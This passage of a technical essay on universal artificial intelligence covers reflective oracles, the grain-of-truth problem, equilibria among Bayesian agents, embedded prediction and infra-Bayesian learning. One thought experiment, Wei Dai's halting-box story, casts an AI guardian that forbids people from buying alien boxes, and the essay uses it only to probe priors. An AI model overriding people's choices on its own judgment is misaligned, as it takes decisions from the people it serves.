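|---|---|---|
| Always | 0% | No |
| 60% of the time | 40% | No |
| 50% of the time | 50% | Either |
| Never | 100% | Yes |

Only the third row is consistent, so the oracle must toss a fair coin. The program is written to do the opposite of the prediction, as in Putnam's argument, but it behaves at random, as the oracle correctly predicted.

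If a program may get stuck without giving any output, the oracle also divides the leftover probability between the possible outputs. Every program with access to the oracle then defines a proper environment, so another program can list all these environments. The mixture over this list is in the class and dominates every member.

An optimal agent for any environment in the class is also in the class, because the oracle lets the agent choose an action even when two are tied. Suppose going left is worth 0.6 and going right 0.5. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability $(0.6 - 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.55$ and asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half. The answer is yes, so the agent goes left. If both actions were worth the same, the probability would be exactly one half, and the agent could safely follow either answer without having to detect the tie.

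Fallenstein and colleagues' existence proof gave no way to construct such an oracle. Leike and colleagues gave a program whose answers converge to one. It lists all possible questions and assigns tentative answers to the first $k$, as probabilities rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It then runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps to check for contradictions. If it finds none, it adds another question, and if no available answer avoids a contradiction, it goes back and revises earlier answers. Each answer changes only finitely many times, but the program never indicates which answers are final.

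With this oracle, the class contains every computable environment that never stops, and all its members are limit computable. It does not contain every limit computable environment, because a program that consults this oracle can't solve the halting problem.

### How the agents come to an equilibrium

Agents that include each other in their environment classes can still play badly. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies where neither agent knows the rules or that it has an opponent. The first repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and could win them all by always choosing heads. The second wins a third and could win two thirds by always choosing tails. Neither changes its strategy, because both have dogmatic priors that keep them from doing so.

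Thompson sampling avoids this outcome because it keeps exploring. Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent uses it over the reflective class, then in any computable game, and for any ε above zero, the probability that an agent's strategy is within ε of the best response tends to one. This holds even if the agents don't know the game and the game doesn't repeat. But the agents learn only about situations they reach, so they may respond badly in others, and here too falling into a trap does not count as a failure.

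*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) returns to Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, where the players know the game and see each other's moves. Three of the four authors had worked on AIXI or on the 2016 solution, and they acknowledge that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove this case. The new paper proves that ordinary Bayesian players, without added exploration, eventually play almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the next round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.

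This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, and a predictable player loses at matching pennies. The players randomise only because the oracle randomises when two actions have exactly the same value.

It also explains why the result does not contradict earlier impossibility proofs. John Nachbar had shown that several reasonable conditions on a class of strategies cannot all hold. One condition is that for every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic strategy that only picks actions the randomising one plays with substantial probability. The reflective class fails this condition because one of its strategies queries the oracle in round $t$ for what the $t$-th program on the list would do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic program on the list therefore disagrees with this strategy in at least one round.

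Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that players fail to learn to predict each other if someone adds a small random real number to each payoff, because exact ties then practically never occur. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class excludes arbitrary real numbers, since programs must be able to generate the payoffs. This is mathematically correct, but it means the result depends on exact ties, which small disturbances in a real game might break.

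### One oracle for every agent

Kosoy objects in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that many reflective oracles exist, and the solution works only if all agents use the same one. In effect, someone has to coordinate the agents' designs in advance. The choice of oracle matters because oracles can differ in the outputs they assign to programs that never halt. Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability rule, however hard to compute, is computable with some reflective oracle. An agent that uses one oracle may therefore fall outside the class of environments considered by an agent that uses another, in which case the grain of truth condition fails again.

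Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind. It is easier to defend for a single agent that must predict both itself and a world that contains no oracles, because it can use the same oracle for both predictions.

This seriously limits what the larger class achieves. The class shows that agents of equal power can have consistent beliefs about each other, which was in doubt, but it does not show that agents with separate origins would arrive at such beliefs.

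### Predicting one's own actions

An agent with a reflective oracle may still treat its own choices as coming from outside the world it predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation. Its agents consider possible "universes", each a rule that gives the probabilities of the agent's own actions as well as its percepts. The agent updates its beliefs on both, so its actions become evidence about the rest of the world.

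This matters when the world contains similar agents. Suppose two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that assigns a 90% chance to the other making the same choice has an expected payoff of 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates.

This way of choosing is evidential decision theory, in which an agent prefers the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects. Since one copy's choice does not affect the other's, a causal reasoner holds the other's choice fixed and defects, gaining 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if it defects. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right. The new framework explains where a belief in similarity could come from, but it does not settle that dispute.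 Two copies of a 1,000-bit program take little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while two unrelated programs of that length take about 2,000. Under a prior that favours short descriptions, agents are therefore more likely to resemble each other than chance would suggest.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, their play converges to what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's strategy is almost the best one according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to the others'. The paper also uses reflective oracles to construct a class of universes that meets the grain-of-truth condition and contains every computable universe. The theorem does not guarantee that two similar agents will cooperate. If both always defect, they never see what would have happened if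 they had cooperated, and may stay wrong about it.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* examines the case without an oracle. In its "joint AIXI", the agent applies Solomonoff's universal predictor to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, but the agent's actions come from a process outside the predictor's class. Since little is known about such actions, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

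The test environment is very simple, with each percept repeating the action just taken. AIXI's usual mixture, which treats actions as given, learns this for every sequence of actions. But for at least one incomputable sequence of actions, the total probability that the joint predictor gives to the correct percepts tends to zero.

Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to one solves the problem in every deterministic environment of AIXI's class that continues forever. This suggests that the joint predictor had kept assigning probability to the sequence ending, rather than to the wrong percept. Whether rescaling also works in random environments is an open problem. How joint AIXI behaves when it chooses its own actions is also open, because it might never produce the sequences that an adversary would choose.

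### A box that answers halting questions

Objects, as well as other agents, could behave incomputably. In a mailing-list message, *is induction unformalizable?*, Wei Dai (2005) imagines aliens who sell black boxes that they claim solve the halting problem. A buyer can enter one program per hour, and the box shows whether that program will ever finish. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can and find no mistake. People want to buy more, but an AI that protects Earth from fraud forbids it. The AI uses a universal prior over computable worlds, so it assigns such boxes zero probability and attributes the sample's success to chance.

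Dai thinks this is a fault in the prior, because people would become more confident as the correct answers accumulated. The obvious reply is that any finite set of answers also has a computable explanation. For example, a table of 1,000 bits can hold a thousand yes-or-no answers.

There is also a much shorter explanation. Of the thousand programs the scientists asked about, some eventually finish, and about ten bits can specify which of those takes the longest. Another program can run that one to the end, then correctly answer "halts" for every program that has finished by then and "never halts" for the rest. If a program can generate the list of questions, doubling the list's length adds only about one bit to this explanation. The universal mixture therefore makes fewer and fewer mistakes in predicting the box. If the box is genuine, each explanation of this kind eventually fails, but another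 with a longer running time replaces it.

So the AI in the story should expect the box to be right about nearly all the next questions, rather than attribute its answers to chance. It should still assign zero probability to the claim that the box will always be right.

An online discussion, *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, has a variant without this pattern. The aliens sell a sheet of paper with the first thousand binary digits of the probability that a random program halts. These digits are patternless, so the argument is that Solomonoff's predictor would give each next digit a 50% chance of being correct, however many digits people had already checked. That would be true of a predictor that had to guess the digits unaided, but an agent that has read the sheet can also consider the short rule "each check will agree with the sheet". Wyeth and Hutter's result about rescaled predictors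 covers this sort of rule in the long run, even when the digits are incomputable.

In a later exchange, *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky gave Dai a more general defence. He argued that Solomonoff's predictor does not need the universe to be computable, because it competes with every computable way of predicting the universe. The bound on its log loss relative to computable predictors holds for any data, so if human reasoning is computable, a person who believes in the box cannot predict much better than Solomonoff's predictor.

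Dai replied by applying Putnam's construction to the ideal predictor, with an opponent powerful enough to compute its guesses. The predictor is then wrong every time, while someone who always guesses 0 is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky answered that the predictor's probabilities would approach one half, so its log loss would stay close to that of someone who treated the bits as coin flips. Dai then pointed out that people can describe numbers they cannot compute. Someone might sensibly bet on an event with a tiny, incomputable probability if the prize were large enough to make up for the odds, and the bound on log loss does not cover such bets.

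Yudkowsky's defence works for prediction, but Dai's last objection shows that it does not automatically extend to decisions. Still, a larger class of environments would not remove the difficulty. A prior that includes worlds with halting boxes gives zero probability to boxes that answer halting questions about programs with access to halting boxes. Dai had earlier proposed weighting worlds by the length of their descriptions in set theory, and found that this excluded a device that could decide every statement of set theory. Any precisely defined prior will give zero weight to some describable worlds, so a designer has to ask how much each omission matters.

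### Learning when the true environment is missing

An agent that has to run on a real computer must also leave out environments that are far more ordinary. The real world almost certainly doesn't exactly match any environment in such an agent's class, a problem learning theorists call nonrealizable. The agent then cannot converge to the true environment, and if it is Bayesian, it may become confident in a hypothesis that leads it to act badly.

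Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that the world always has more capacity than an agent inside it, however large the agent becomes, because the agent is part of the world. They model an agent as a small region of a larger computation, such as a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which simple rules can reproduce any program. They conclude that an agent should keep adapting instead of settling on a final solution. However, their proof is for agents whose goal is to keep behaving in new but predictable ways, which rewards continual learning by design, and an agent with a simpler goal might reasonably stop adapting.

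One remedy is to compare the agent with the best hypothesis in its class instead of the true environment. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes guarantees in which regret has two parts. One grows more slowly than the number of cycles, as in ordinary learning. The other is proportional to the number of cycles multiplied by the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. An agent with a nearly correct model thus keeps losing a little in every cycle. Such guarantees are common for prediction, but theorists have proved far fewer for agents that act.

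Kosoy's research programme has developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is roughly a set of probability distributions instead of a single distribution. The set can leave open whatever the agent cannot model. The agent judges each policy by its lowest expected reward across the distributions in the set, as if an opponent called Murphy chose the worst case.

Suppose an agent has two slot machines that pay 1 or nothing. The first pays with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 1. The exact probabilities change from cycle to cycle in a way too complicated for the agent to model. An agent that replaced each range with its midpoint would choose the second machine, at 0.70 against 0.65, and its expected total over a thousand cycles could be as low as 400. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses the first machine, which gives it an expected total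 of at least 600, but it earns less than it could have if the second machine pays more often than the first.

The agent starts with several such sets and learns from experience which ones fit. If the true environment always stays within one set, the aim is for the agent's average reward to approach at least the best amount that set guarantees, which is 0.6 per cycle in the example. The agent's class therefore needs only a set of distributions wide enough to include the true environment, not an exact description of it.

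By 2023, Kosoy's programme had a consistent rule for updating these beliefs and an analysis of regret for a generalised kind of bandit, but extending that analysis to reinforcement learning in general was left for further research. Traps remain a separate problem. The designer also has to decide how wide the sets should be. If they are too narrow, the true environment may be outside all of them, and the guarantee no longer applies. A set that allows both slot machines any probability from 0 to 1 always includes the true probabilities, but it cannot guarantee the agent a reward above zero.
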